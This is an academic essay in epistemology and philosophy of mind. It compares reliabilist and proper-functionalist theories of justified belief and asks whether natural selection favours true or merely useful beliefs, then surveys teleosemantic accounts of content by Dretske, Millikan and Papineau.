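Goldman does not require the believer to know any of this history. People forget how they learned most of what they know, and animals and young children have no views about where their beliefs come from, but he thinks they can all have justified beliefs. He makes an exception when someone ignores evidence against a belief. In his example, Jones has genuine memories of being seven, but his parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him falsely that he had amnesia at that age and later developed false memories of it. Jones goes on believing his memories. His beliefs come from a reliable process, but it seems wrong to call them justified. Goldman therefore adds that the believer must have no other reliable or conditionally reliable process available that would have led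 him to drop the belief. For Jones, considering what his parents said would have been such a process. Schmitt's clause about doubts deals with the same problem without appealing to reliability, while Goldman's condition uses reliability alone. His condition is also roughly what Meeker wanted from a reliabilist Hume.

### What proper functionalists add

Alvin Plantinga proposed the best-known version of proper functionalism in 1993. His subject is warrant, which he defines as whatever makes the difference between knowledge and mere true belief. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proper Functionalism* sets out the theory, a belief has warrant, to a first approximation, if and only if:

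- the faculties that formed it are working properly;
- those faculties have the purpose of producing true beliefs;
- their design is a good one, so that beliefs formed in this way, in the right sort of environment, are very likely to be true;
- the believer is in the sort of environment for which the faculties were designed.

Plantinga thinks of a design plan as a set of triples, each giving a circumstance, the response a faculty should make to it and the purpose of that response. He believes the plan ultimately comes from God, whereas Millikan and Peter Graham explain it by evolution. In *Epistemic Entitlement* (2012), Graham applies the idea to entitlement, the good standing a belief can have without being based on reasons, as when someone simply sees that a door is open. On his account, entitlement consists in the normal functioning of a process that has persisted partly because it reliably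 forms true beliefs, which makes reliably forming true beliefs its selected-effect function.

Michael Bergmann's theory of justification is similar to Plantinga's theory, but it drops the requirement about the believer's actual environment and adds that the believer must not take the belief to be defeated. Some of the disagreement between Plantinga and Goldman is only apparent, because Plantinga asks more of a belief than justification. Bergmann and Goldman, however, disagree about what makes a belief justified.

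### Reliable by accident

In 1980 Laurence BonJour described a man called Norman who has a completely reliable power of clairvoyance, but no evidence that such powers exist or that he has one. His clairvoyance leads him to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Most people who consider the case deny that this belief is justified, even though a reliable process produced it. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, counts this among the three most important problems for Goldman, and concludes from it that reliability is not sufficient for justification.

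Plantinga describes a man with a brain lesion that gives him mostly false beliefs. The lesion also causes a process that makes him believe he has a brain lesion, and this process is never wrong. Plantinga thinks the man obviously does not know that he has a lesion. In his view, the belief lacks warrant because it comes from a malfunction, which leads to the truth only by accident.

A reliabilist can reply with the rule that Goldman introduced for Jones, since Norman could have reflected that he had no grounds for an opinion about the President, and would then have given it up. Another reply is to appeal to the approved list, which does not include clairvoyance. This explains well why we refuse to call Norman's belief justified, but it may not show that the belief is unjustified. If investigators tested Norman and added clairvoyance to the list, his next belief would be justified even if nobody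 told him the results. For the lesion, a reliabilist can say that the relevant process is whatever the lesion does to the man's beliefs in general, which is very unreliable. Goldman similarly proposes that a belief-forming process should be able to take inputs with any content. He wants to exclude the process of believing whatever the Pope asserts, which would be perfectly reliable if the Pope were infallible. A matching restriction on outputs would exclude a process that can yield only one belief.

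Proper functionalists can answer more simply that neither belief has warrant, because neither process has the function of producing true beliefs. But this works for Norman only while his power is new. Suppose his descendants inherit it, and it spreads because it gives them true beliefs. It will then have acquired that function, and a descendant who knows as little about it as Norman did will have warranted beliefs about where the president is. A proper functionalist can accept this and compare the descendant with a child who trusts her eyes while knowing nothing about vision. BonJour's complaint, however, was that Norman's belief is irrational from his own point of view, and having clairvoyant ancestors he has never heard of would not change that. The case therefore counts against both views if a believer needs some reason to trust the source. If not, proper functionalism has an advantage,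 but only until the power acquires its function.

### A deceiving world

Reliabilism has the opposite problem with a case that Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised in 1983. A deceiving demon produces all the experiences of a community of people just like us. The victims respond to their experiences as we do, and their beliefs seem as well justified as ours, though nearly all of them are false. Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* treats this as a problem about explanation. Taking our experience at face value gives us warrant, and it also reliably leads us to true beliefs. Reliabilists want the reliability to help explain the warrant, but the victims seem to have the warrant without the reliability.

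Goldman had already considered a benevolent demon who arranges the world so that wishful thinking usually leads to true beliefs. He was unsure whether to accept that wishful thinking justifies beliefs in that world, to judge a process only by its reliability when nobody is manipulating the environment, or to judge it by its reliability in our own world. The last two options would also count the beliefs of the deceiving demon's victims as justified, since their perception would be reliable here. But Goldman saw that a benevolent demon, inactive until now, might be about to make wishful thinking reliable in our world too. In the end he suggested that the theory should explain why we call beliefs justified, which depends on which processes we believe to be reliable. The demon cases are then no longer a problem for the theory, but it also no longer tells us whether we are right to call those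 beliefs justified.

On Bergmann's theory, the victims' beliefs are justified as long as their faculties work properly according to a design like ours. Those faculties would lead them to the truth in the environment they were designed for, and they can still work properly outside it, just as a heart can be healthy in a patient who has lost too much blood for it to circulate. Graham defends a similar answer in *Why Should Warrant Persist in Demon Worlds?* (2020), which distinguishes two grades of warrant. A process that functions normally gives some warrant in every world if it is reliable in normal conditions.

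This gives a better explanation than Goldman's suggestions, because there is a reason to judge a faculty by the conditions it was made for. But if functions come from selection, the explanation covers only some of the demon's victims. It covers a person the demon captured last week, because her eyes have the usual history. If the demon had deceived her ancestors for as long as they had eyes, true beliefs could not explain why those eyes persisted, and she would have no warrant. Yet her experiences and reasoning could be the same in both cases, and her beliefs seemed justified because of this sameness. Plantinga can avoid this result by supposing that God designed the victims for another environment, but an evolutionary theorist cannot.

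### Functions that seldom succeed, and functions other than truth

Working properly does not guarantee frequent success, as the example of sperm shows. Suppose an animal has a faculty that makes it believe a predator is near at every rustle, and selection kept the faculty because the belief was true one time in a hundred. The faculty would be working as it should even when it gave a false alarm. If that were enough for warrant, all of these beliefs would be warranted, although the animal would be right far more often if it always believed the opposite.

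Every careful proper functionalist therefore requires reliability somewhere. Plantinga requires it through a good design. Graham's 2012 account makes reliability part of the function itself. His *Proper Functionalism and the Organizational Theory of Functions* instead requires separately that the process have the function of forming true beliefs and that it be reliable in normal conditions when it functions normally. If the two requirements are separate, the alarm fulfils a truth-related function but gives no warrant. On the 2012 account, the alarm never had the required function, because it did not persist by being reliable.

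Cottrell takes the 2012 approach to Hume's custom. He builds reliability into its function and therefore counts its authority as epistemic. He gives helpful falsehoods only practical authority, but he also considers a harder case, in which a person's false beliefs about her intellectual abilities give her the confidence to take on ambitious research and learn important truths. The faculty here serves knowledge by producing falsehoods. Cottrell gives it "zetetic" authority, meaning authority in matters of enquiry, but denies that the flattering beliefs themselves have any epistemic standing.

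That seems right, but if truth decides which kind of authority a faculty has, reliabilists could conclude that they were right about what matters to a theory of knowledge.

A slightly different case supports the proper functionalist. Suppose that a mechanism makes sick people confident of recovery, that it exists because confidence helps them, and that nine in ten do recover. A reliabilist who requires no more than 90% reliability must call their confidence justified. But the mechanism takes no account of their chances, and would make them just as confident if they had a disease that killed nearly everyone. On Plantinga's theory, the belief lacks warrant because the mechanism's purpose is not to produce true beliefs. A reliabilist could reply that the mechanism is unreliable once we also count deadlier diseases. Deciding which cases to count is the most persistent problem for reliabilism.

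### Which process, and in which environment?

Goldman's Jones sees what he takes to be a mountain goat. Suppose his eyesight is right 95% of the time in general and 70% of the time when he glimpses a distant animal (these figures are invented). It may do worse with distant goats at dusk. The process that formed his belief belongs to all these types. If we describe the process so narrowly that it has happened only once, its reliability is either 0 or 100%, depending on whether there was a goat. In the notation above, *r*(*T*, *E*) has no definite value until someone chooses *T* and *E*, and neither the belief nor its truth determines which to choose. This is the generality problem. Goldman called it critical in 1979, but could say only that we ordinarily describe processes quite broadly. Richard Feldman raised it in detail in 1985.

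One common answer, which Qu attributes to Alston's *How to Think about Reliability* (1995) among others, is to use psychology to choose *T*. A process that has no causal role in the believer's mind does not count, which excludes types such as "seeing things on a Tuesday". Qu thinks that Hume could have said something similar, because Hume set out to map the distinct powers of the mind. But a single belief can still come from several real processes. In Hume's psychology, the belief that a mangosteen tree will bear fruit comes from custom, probable reasoning and the imagination in a broad sense. Qu suggests that Hume could narrow these down with our ordinary judgements about which processes matter. "The imagination", for example, seems too broad. Qu does not claim that this would always leave exactly one process.

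An appeal to function could supply both *T* and *E*. *T* would be the process that selection kept because it produced true beliefs, and *E* would be the environment in which it did so. This has the advantage of excluding the lesion without a special rule about content, and it gives a reason to judge a demon's victim by how her eyes work in ordinary light. The appeal need not be limited to inherited faculties. Graham (2014), in *Warrant, Functions, History*, argues that a process can also acquire a function through trial-and-error learning, so a birdwatcher's trained eye could count as a process in its own right.

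But vision as a whole has a function, and so may the part of it that recognizes faces or judges distance. When Jones sees his goat, several such mechanisms are at work, and some are more reliable than others. A theorist could choose the narrowest mechanism that has its own function, but would then need a reason to ignore the wider system, which also has a function.

Specifying the environment in which to measure reliability is no easier. On Millikan's account, a mechanism's normal conditions are those that explain its past successes. For sperm, these include an egg within reach, and in those conditions even sperm might often succeed. If proper functionalists measure reliability only in normal conditions, nearly any process will count as reliable. This includes the alarm that is right once in a hundred times, because the conditions that explain its successes include a predator in the bushes.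 To exclude the alarm, they must measure reliability across all the conditions in which ancestors used the mechanism, including those in which it failed. They must then decide how far back to go and how much weight to give to fog, dusk and distance, and they can't work out either from the mechanism's function.

Plantinga found a related gap in his own theory. In his example, his Chevrolet van has been towed away and destroyed, but he has just won another in a contest. He has not heard about either event. His belief that he owns a Chevrolet van is true by luck and is not knowledge, although his faculties are working well on the planet they were designed for. Plantinga responded by requiring that the believer's immediate circumstances, or "mini-environment", also be favourable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since admitted that several of his attempts to define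 "favourable" were unsatisfactory.

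## Does selection favour true beliefs or only useful ones?

Proper functionalists who explain functions by evolution assume that perception and memory persisted because they gave our ancestors true beliefs. The philosopher W. V. Quine, quoted in Scientific American's *The Evolution of Common Sense*, gave the usual reason: creatures whose inductions always fail have "a pathetic, but praiseworthy, tendency to die before reproducing their kind". But beliefs affect survival mainly through the actions they cause. If a false belief leads to the same action as a true one, or to a better action, selection will not favour the true belief. The function of our faculties might then be to produce useful beliefs, whether or not they are true. Similarly, training a network on people's approval might favour pleasing answers over accurate ones.

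### An alarm that is usually false

Suppose a predator is nearby on 1% of the occasions when a small animal is feeding. The grass rustles on 90% of the occasions when a predator is nearby and on 30% of the others. Staying put when a predator is nearby lowers the animal's fitness by 100 units on average, fleeing needlessly lowers it by 1, and the other two outcomes don't affect it (these figures are invented).

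A predator is near on 10 of 1,000 occasions. The animal hears a rustle on 9 of those 10 and on 297 of the other 990, so the chance of a predator given a rustle is 9/306, or about 2.9%. Staying when a predator is near does 100 times as much harm as fleeing when none is. If *p* is the chance of a predator, the average harm is 100*p* from staying and 1 − *p* from fleeing, so fleeing is better whenever *p* is above 1/101, or about 1%. The animal therefore does best to flee at every rustle, although about 97% of its alarms are false.

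Now suppose the animal flees because each rustle makes it believe a predator is near. When it hears no rustle, it believes there is none. Its beliefs are true on 702 of the 1,000 occasions, and it loses 397 units through its mistakes. An animal that never believed a predator was near, and never fled, would be right on 990 occasions and lose 1,000 units. Selection would favour the first animal, even though its beliefs are much less accurate.

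This conclusion depends on what the rustle makes the animal believe. The animal might instead judge, accurately, that the risk is about 3%, and it might flee from any risk above 1%. McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, raise this possibility with the example of people who look both ways before crossing a road even when they are almost sure that nothing is coming. They believe only that there might be a car, a belief that is true even if the road is empty.

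Behaviour can sometimes show which description is right. If the animal hurts its leg, so that it loses 5 units by fleeing needlessly, the break-even point rises to 5/105, or about 4.8%, and the animal should ignore the rustle. An animal with an accurate sense of the risk could do this by adjusting its policy to the losses, but one that simply believed a predator was near would still run. If the losses never change, the animal would behave the same way under both descriptions, so frequent false alarms are poor evidence that selection has favoured false beliefs.

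### Rats that play safe

In *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, the philosopher Stephen Stich (1985) uses a real case of caution to attack the idea that evolution must have made us rational. He describes experiments in which John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then enough radiation to make them ill. After a single episode, the rats strongly avoided the flavour. Other laboratories found the same effect even when the radiation came 12 hours after the meal. The rats did not learn to avoid the cage where they had eaten, or pellets of an unusual size.

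A rat in this state behaves as if it believed that anything with that flavour would make it ill. The belief would be false in the laboratory, and Stich suspected that it would usually be false in the wild too, because rats probably catch many illnesses that have nothing to do with unusual food. He had no figures for this, but pointed out that natural selection would explain it, since avoiding harmless food does a rat little harm and eating poison may kill it. In a 1990 book, he made the same argument about any animal that eats many kinds of food. He also questioned whether evolution reliably produces the best available design, so accurate faculties might have failed to evolve even where accuracy would have been an advantage.

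Stich recognizes that aversions may not be beliefs. He replies that selection could just as well produce ways of reasoning that are usually wrong but are right when it matters most. That is possible, but the rats do not show that it has happened, since they may avoid the food without believing anything about it. Richard Feldman's *Rationality, Reliability, and Natural Selection* similarly objects that some of Stich's criticisms rely on unsubstantiated interpretations of psychological experiments.

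### Paul and the tiger

In *Evolution versus Naturalism*, Plantinga uses the gap between truth and usefulness to argue against naturalism, the view that there is no God or anything like God. He asks how likely it is that our faculties are reliable if naturalism is true and we evolved. The answer depends on whether the content of a belief affects behaviour. Most naturalists think a belief is a structure of neurons, and Plantinga finds it hard to see how the structure's meaning, as opposed to its electrical and chemical properties, could move a muscle. He therefore gives a probability of 0.7 to the view that content has no effect. In that case selection could not favour true content, and he puts the chance of reliable faculties at 0.2. If content does have an effect, he puts it at 0.9. The overall probability of reliable faculties is 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.41.

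Plantinga treats these numbers as very rough, and thinks we may be unable to estimate the probability at all. Either way, he argues that anyone who accepts both naturalism and evolution has a reason to doubt their faculties, and therefore everything they believe, including naturalism and evolution.

Plantinga thinks that false beliefs could serve an animal well even if content does affect behaviour. He imagines a prehistoric man, Paul, who wants to pet a tiger but believes that the best way to pet it is to run away. Paul survives, but he would presumably run away from a puppy too. Plantinga realizes that one lucky error is not enough, so he also imagines that Paul believes every plant and animal is a witch. When Paul thinks "that witch is dangerous" about a tiger, his belief is false because the tiger isn't a witch. But he still expects the tiger to attack, and he may expect everything else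 that we would. This example shows how most of someone's beliefs could be false and still useful, but it does not count against the claim that beliefs are for accurate expectations.

Boudry and Vlerick (2014), in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth*, object that Plantinga treats content as a label that could be attached to any brain state. If someone swaps the stickers on the 3 and 4 keys of a calculator, the machine works as before, but this does not show that it would work just as well if the keys had different meanings. A key's meaning depends on how it is connected to the rest of the machine. They borrow another example from the philosopher Stephen Law, in which a state typically makes thirsty people walk five miles south. That state is likely to be the belief that there is water five miles south, and unlikely to be the belief that the water is to the north. David Papineau goes further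 and uses the success of actions to define what makes a belief true.

Some philosophers identify a belief's content with physical properties of the brain. Plantinga replies that these properties cause the same behaviour whether the belief is true or false, so he gives each belief an even chance of being true. The probability that at least three-quarters of 1,000 independent beliefs are true is then less than 10⁻⁵⁸. But Plantinga ignores the results of the behaviour. A thirsty man who believes there is water to the south walks south in either case, but finds water only if his belief is true. Beliefs from the same faculty are also not independent, since good eyesight makes many of them true at once.

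Plantinga also says that our minds are for producing adaptive behaviour and not true beliefs, but one function doesn't rule out the other. Cottrell points out that the heart and the lungs both keep us alive and still have different functions. In the same way, a faculty can have the function of producing true beliefs if that is how it helped our ancestors. We would still need to show that it did help them in that way.

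### Seeing what pays

The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman thinks that selection did not favour truth, at least in perception. He compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen, which help us use the machine without showing us its circuits. Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) tested this idea with "interface games", in which simulated organisms with different ways of perceiving compete for resources.

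Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a simple version. A resource comes in 11 quantities, and an organism sees each quantity as either red or green. The payoffs, from smallest quantity to largest, might be 0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2 and 0, because too much is as bad as too little. An accurate organism, in the sense used in these models, keeps the quantities in order, for example by seeing 1 to 5 as red and 6 to 11 as green. Its green quantities are worth 11 on average and its red ones 9.2, so the colours are little help in choosing. An organism tuned to payoffs might see 4 to 8 as green and everything else as red. Its green quantities are worth 17.6 on average and its red ones 4. The organisms reproduce according to their payoffs, with occasional mutations, and after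 hundreds of generations those tuned to payoffs nearly always dominate.

*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2020) also presents a mathematical proof that a strategy that maximizes expected payoff without estimating the true state of the world does consistently better than one that tries to estimate it. In an interview reported in ISPR's *You’re an ‘avatar in a VR game,’ scientist claims* (2026), Hoffman drew the drastic conclusion that there is exactly zero probability that we see a rock because there really is a rock.

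The alarm example shows why such a result need not be so drastic. An animal that hears a rustle and treats the most likely explanation as certain will stay put and sometimes be eaten. If it instead weighs the consequences of being wrong, it will flee, but it can do so using an accurate estimate of the risk.

Critics have also objected to the design of the games. A critic quoted by Leiter Reports (2019), a philosophy blog, points out that the winning organisms do represent payoffs accurately. The game separates payoffs from quantities and rewards organisms for tracking payoffs. The Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?* objects that the supposedly accurate organism starts with useless categories, and that the simulations equate what an organism sees with what it does.

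Berke and colleagues accept the basic design but give the organisms more than one task. A frog might need moderately salty water for its eggs and fresh water to find food. If it saw only whether water was good for eggs, very salty and very fresh pools would look the same, and it would often search for food in the wrong place. In the main simulations, 1,000 organisms each made 100 choices per generation for 1,500 generations. The organisms always knew which payoffs currently applied, but they could not change how they saw the resource to suit the task. Accurate perception came to dominate in 8% of the simulations with one task, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

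The number of tasks mattered less when the tasks were very different. Two nearly identical tasks led to inaccurate perception in 90% of simulations, but when the payoffs for two tasks overlapped by only about half, accurate perception won in 91%.

This is the best answer to Hoffman's simulations, and it applies to beliefs as well. The belief that there is a river to the north can help someone to drink, fish or avoid a flood. A false belief that helped with one of these aims would probably interfere with the others. But Berke and colleagues assume that our aims cannot reshape what we see, which many psychologists dispute. They also count an organism as accurate if its perceptions merely keep quantities in the right order, which is much weaker than their conclusion that we "perceive the world as it is". They allow that Hoffman may be right about animals with very few aims, such as dung beetles.

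Even Hoffman's winning organisms have accurate expectations of a kind. A frog that sees a pool as good for eggs can rightly expect its eggs to hatch there, although it cannot tell whether a bad pool is too salty or too fresh. Hume thought custom gives us expectations that match the course of nature, while the forces behind it remain hidden. The simulations challenge the view that perception shows us how things are in themselves more than they challenge Hume's more modest claim.

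### Positive illusions

McKay, a psychologist, and Dennett, a philosopher, look for false beliefs that are useful in themselves. They exclude delusions caused by brain damage, which are malfunctions, and errors that are only side effects of a useful bias. A smoke detector that gives some false alarms is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms themselves are not useful, because a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still.

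McKay and Dennett rule out several other candidates and settle on positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about ourselves, our future or people close to us. In one study they cite, 86% of parents thought that their child had more good qualities than the average child, and parents with this bias tended to find parenthood more satisfying. Such a belief might make people take better care of their children. It might also be true, since many children are above average.

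McKay and Dennett's most striking evidence comes from a late-1980s study of gay men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier. Two-thirds of the men died before the study ended. Those who scored high on "realistic acceptance" of death typically died nine months sooner than those who scored low. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and how healthy the men said they were. McKay and Dennett suggest that unrealistic hope may help the body by reducing stress.

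But some of the men may have sensed a decline that these measures missed, and accepted death because they were already dying. The study also measured how long people lived, not how many descendants they had, so it is only indirect evidence about selection. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that useful false beliefs are common but that the case for positive illusions is weak. In *Our Evolving Beliefs about Evolved Misbelief*, their reply to commentators, McKay and Dennett try to find a middle way between those who see no convincing evidence of useful false beliefs and those who think the evidence is obvious.

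McKay and Dennett expect to find a tendency to form certain beliefs without good evidence, which would have the function of encouraging care, effort or recovery. They regard this as an exception and think true beliefs are usually more useful. Even if they are right, the mechanisms behind these beliefs do not have the function of producing falsehoods, since a mother's belief that her son is unusually clever would help just as much if it were true.

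### Where accuracy pays

The claim that the function of belief is accurate expectation is most plausible for beliefs about our everyday surroundings, such as where the river is or what fire does. For accuracy to be a selected-effect function, it must help explain why the faculty persisted. When the same beliefs help with many different aims, their accuracy explains all these successes, which no single useful action does. Experience also exposes mistakes quickly. People wearing lenses that invert or distort what they see are badly disabled at first, but McKay and Dennett report that they adjust within days.

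The claim that selection favours true beliefs is weaker when a belief serves mainly one aim and one kind of mistake is far more harmful than the other, as with poison and predators. An animal may sense risk accurately, but if it always responds the same way, there may be little reason to say that its state is for accuracy rather than just for making it flee. Beliefs about ourselves and the people we love are a harder case, because even false ones can affect our confidence, our care for others and perhaps our health, and everyday experience may never clearly contradict them.

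Natural selection also offers little support for accuracy in abstract matters. Plantinga points out that almost no one needs to prove Gödel's theorems to survive and reproduce. Cottrell finds a similar limit in Hume, who thought custom was suited to reasoning about common life but not about the origin of worlds. Even simple reasoning can depend on the subject. Stich describes an experiment in which only 5 of 128 students could say which cards to uncover to test an abstract "if" rule. When a similar rule concerned stamps on sealed envelopes, 22 of 24 people got it right.

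Abstract beliefs need not be mostly false. Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of failing to distinguish common-sense beliefs from scientific ones. An astronomer's belief about a distant galaxy depends on instruments, mathematics and other people's criticism, which can make it accurate even though no ancestor benefited from such a belief. If her way of reasoning about galaxies has the function of being accurate, it probably acquired that function through learning.

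## How can a function give a mental state its content?

A belief can be accurate only if it has a content, so anyone who thinks that beliefs are for accurate expectations still has to explain where their content comes from. Words get their meaning largely from the thoughts of the people who use them, but thoughts cannot get theirs in the same way, because each thought would then need another to interpret it. So, as Papineau (2016) argues in *Teleosemantics*, some states must have a meaning that does not depend on interpretation by further thoughts. Since the mid-1980s, proponents of teleosemantics have tried to derive this meaning from functions.

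Teleosemantic theories hold that a state represents whatever it is supposed to correspond to. When Joan sees a fox and believes that a cat is there, she is in a state that is supposed to occur when there is a cat. There is no cat, so her belief is false. "Supposed to" has the same sense here as in "a heart is supposed to pump". It should not refer to anyone's intentions, since intentions also have contents that need explaining. A speedometer represents speed because people built it and use it for that purpose. Dretske, in *Experience as Representation*, calls this conventional representation, and notes that presumably nobody gave the events in our brains their meaning. Most teleosemantic theories therefore rely on selected-effect functions, which come from evolution or learning.

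The theories differ over whether a state's content depends on what produces the state or on what uses it. A complete theory also has to explain why a state represents anything at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have tended to concentrate instead on why it represents one thing and not another.

### Dretske: the function of indicating

Fred Dretske's theory begins with information. On the definition in Dretske (1983), *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, a signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

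P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. For example, a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading makes this certain, and only if the driver could not have been certain without it.

Dretske had three reasons for holding that a signal carries the information that something is so only if it gives that fact a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal might give each of two facts a probability of 0.91 but give less than 0.9 to both being true, so it would carry each piece of information without carrying the two together. Information would also disappear as signals passed it on. If *C* makes *B* 91% likely and *B* makes *A* 91% likely, *C* may make *A* only about 83% likely. Finally, Dretske wanted information to be enough for knowledge. Someone who draws a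 ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability is 0.94.

On this definition, information cannot be false. A gauge that sticks at "half full" while the tank is empty does not carry the information that there is petrol in the tank. But beliefs can be false, so having a belief cannot simply mean carrying information. A signal also carries many pieces of information at once. The sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing and, usually, that someone is pressing the button.

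Dretske used functions to deal with both problems. As Skokowski explains in *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske's later theory is that *X* represents *F* if and only if *X* has the function of indicating *F*, where indicating something means carrying the information that it is so. The stuck gauge still has the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, so it misrepresents the amount. The later theory also replaces *k* with background or "channel" conditions, such as intact wiring, because what a receiver knows itself has content.

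We apply the theory to an animal by asking what a state indicated in the past, and which of those things explains why evolution or learning gave the state its present role. Suppose a state in a rat's brain occurs only when a light is on. At first it has no effect on what the rat does. Then an experimenter sets a lever to deliver food whenever the light is on, and the rewards strengthen the connection between the state and pressing the lever. The state now makes the rat press the lever because it indicated the light, so it has acquired the function of indicating the light. If a blow to the head later produces the state while the light is off, the rat misrepresents the light as on.

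Dretske also used learning in two other ways. In a 1995 book he used it to distinguish beliefs from experiences. The indicator functions of our senses come from evolution, whereas those of beliefs come from the individual's own history. Earlier, in 1986, he had used learning to explain why our states represent distal things. When a woman sees a chair, her visual state indicates both the chair and the light it reflects. But if an animal can learn any number of new ways to detect the same distal thing, no fixed list of proximal signals goes with its state. Philosophers disagree about whether this explanation works, and it seems to imply that an animal born with its senses ready for use could not misperceive anything until it had learned. By 1988 Dretske still required learning for content that explains behaviour, but he appeared to no longer require it for all content.

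The requirement of certainty also causes trouble. The small animal in the previous section fled at every rustle, although a predator was present for only about 3% of them. Its alarm never indicated a predator in Dretske's sense, unless the channel conditions ruled out every other source of rustling, so it is hard to see how the alarm could have acquired the function of indicating one.

### Millikan: what the consumer needed

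On Ruth Millikan's theory, a signal can have content without ever having guaranteed anything. She regards every representation as a message that a producer makes for one or more consumers, which respond to it. Selection or learning must have shaped producer and consumer to work together. We can then work out what a signal means as follows.

1. Identify the consumer's function, the effect by which earlier consumers of its type helped to preserve or multiply that type.
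2. Consider the past occasions on which consumers achieved this effect in the way that explains why there are still consumers of that type. Millikan calls this the "Normal" way, with a capital N, and it may be rare.
3. Work out which systematic correspondence between signals and conditions in the world helps to explain those successes.
4. Apply the correspondence to the present signal. The condition that goes with the signal is its content.

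In one of Millikan's standard examples, a beaver slaps its tail on the water and other beavers nearby dive for cover. The beaver that splashes is the producer of the signal, and the ones that dive are its consumers. Diving has the function of getting them away from danger. In the past it did so when there was danger at the place and time of the splash, and otherwise it wasted energy. A splash at place *l* and time *t* therefore means that there is danger at *l* at *t*, and it is false if there is none. Even if most splashes were false alarms, they would still mean danger, because what a splash means depends only on the cases in which diving succeeded.

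The honeybee's dance has more parts that can vary. A bee that has found nectar returns to the hive and performs a waggling run, whose direction depends on the direction of the nectar and whose duration depends on the distance. Other bees watch the dance and fly off accordingly. *Representation in Cognitive Science* (Shea 2018) supposes for illustration that two seconds of vertical waggling sends them 400 metres towards the sun. Such flights fed earlier colonies because there was nectar at that distance and in that direction, so the dance means that there is nectar there. If distance increases in proportion to time, three seconds would mean 600 metres, even if no bee had waggled for three seconds before. A mistaken dance is still false if the bees that follow it come across other nectar on the way, because that was not how dances helped earlier colonies.

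To reach the nectar, the bees also needed gravity to stay constant on the way. But gravity was the same whichever dance they saw, so it does not help to explain why this particular dance was useful. "There is nectar somewhere nearby" would be too vague a content, because it does not explain why it was useful to fly 400 metres and not 800.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin object that we cannot get truth and falsity by adding a function to a correlation, because a state may have the function of guiding an animal's responses without having the function of representing how things are. Mann and Pain (2021), in *Teleosemantics and the hard problem of content*, agree that a correlation is not a content, but deny that Millikan's theory needs correlations to supply content. A correlation is a statistical relation between types of thing, such as the number of rings in trees and their ages, whereas a correspondence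 relates one signal to one condition. The consumer's function determines which correspondence a signal is supposed to have, and the signal is false if it does not hold.

This seems enough to make a bee's dance true or false, but it does not explain how someone can believe that the morning star is bright without believing that the evening star is, even though both are the planet Venus. Hutto and Myin think that a theory of content should explain how we represent one thing in different ways. Mann and Pain reply that Millikan deals with such cases without assuming that the contents differ, so her theory does not have to explain such a difference.

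### Papineau: begin with desires

David Papineau also explains a state's content by what the state leads to, not by what causes it. If a consumer has the function of achieving an end *E*, and it responds to a representation *R* with behaviour *B*, then *R* represents the condition *C* that ensures *B* leads to *E*. Papineau's example is the vervet monkeys of Kenya, which have different alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. They respond to the first call by running into trees, to the second by looking up, and to the third by looking down. Looking up is a useful response to eagles, so the call that prompts it means that there is an eagle. It would still mean this if clouds and aeroplanes set off most of these calls.

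In creatures with beliefs and desires, the end comes from a desire. A desire's content is the effect for which evolution or learning favoured desires of that type. Papineau adds that this effect must be the desire's specific function, meaning its own immediate contribution to the whole system. For example, the specific function of the desire for water is to get water into the body. If the stomach then fails to absorb the water, the desire has not failed, just as the heart has not failed when the lungs do not supply oxygen.

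Once we know what a desire is for, we can work out the content of a belief. According to Papineau, a belief's content is roughly the condition that guarantees that actions based on that belief and a desire will satisfy the desire. Suppose a man wants food, and one of his beliefs makes him go to the fridge. His desire is for getting him food, and going to the fridge will achieve this if there is food in the fridge. So the content of his belief is that there is food in the fridge.

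But this belief alone would not have made him go to the fridge. He must also have beliefs about where the fridge is, where he is and whether he can walk that far. Papineau therefore applies the rule to whole sets of beliefs first, and then compares different sets that contain the same belief. Let *a* be the belief we want to interpret. Combined with *b*, it makes the man go to the kitchen. A month later he moves the fridge, and *a* combined with *c* makes him go to the garage. The first pair leads to food if there is food in the fridge and the fridge is in the kitchen. The second leads to food if there is food in the fridge and the fridge is in the garage. Both conditions include food being in the fridge, so this is the content of *a*.

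This method requires beliefs to occur in varied combinations, because if two beliefs always occurred together, we could not compare sets to find out what each contributed. Even if the method works, all of the man's beliefs might be true and he might still not get the food, because success also depends on things he may have no beliefs about, such as the strength of gravity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the theory needs a further change, but that it is unclear what the change should be.

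The contents of some desires are also hard to explain by the effects the desires were favoured for producing. A man may be the first person ever to want to bury a broken iPhone 12 under a magnolia tree. People want sunny weather, though wanting it cannot bring it about. Papineau could reply that these desires are made up of concepts that already have contents because of their role in simpler beliefs and desires. We can combine these concepts in new ways, as we combine old words in a new sentence. This reply is promising, but he would have to explain in detail how concepts get their contents from whole beliefs and desires.

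Papineau's theory also bears on the worry that evolution favours useful beliefs over true ones. False alarms may be common, but Papineau points out that a monkey benefits from looking up only when there is an eagle, not when there is just a cloud. He also imagines a thirsty monkey that sets off towards a stream because it believes there is water there. The stream is dry, but the monkey finds a pool on the way. Its thirst has led to a drink, but the belief has not done its own job of guiding the monkey to water in the stream.

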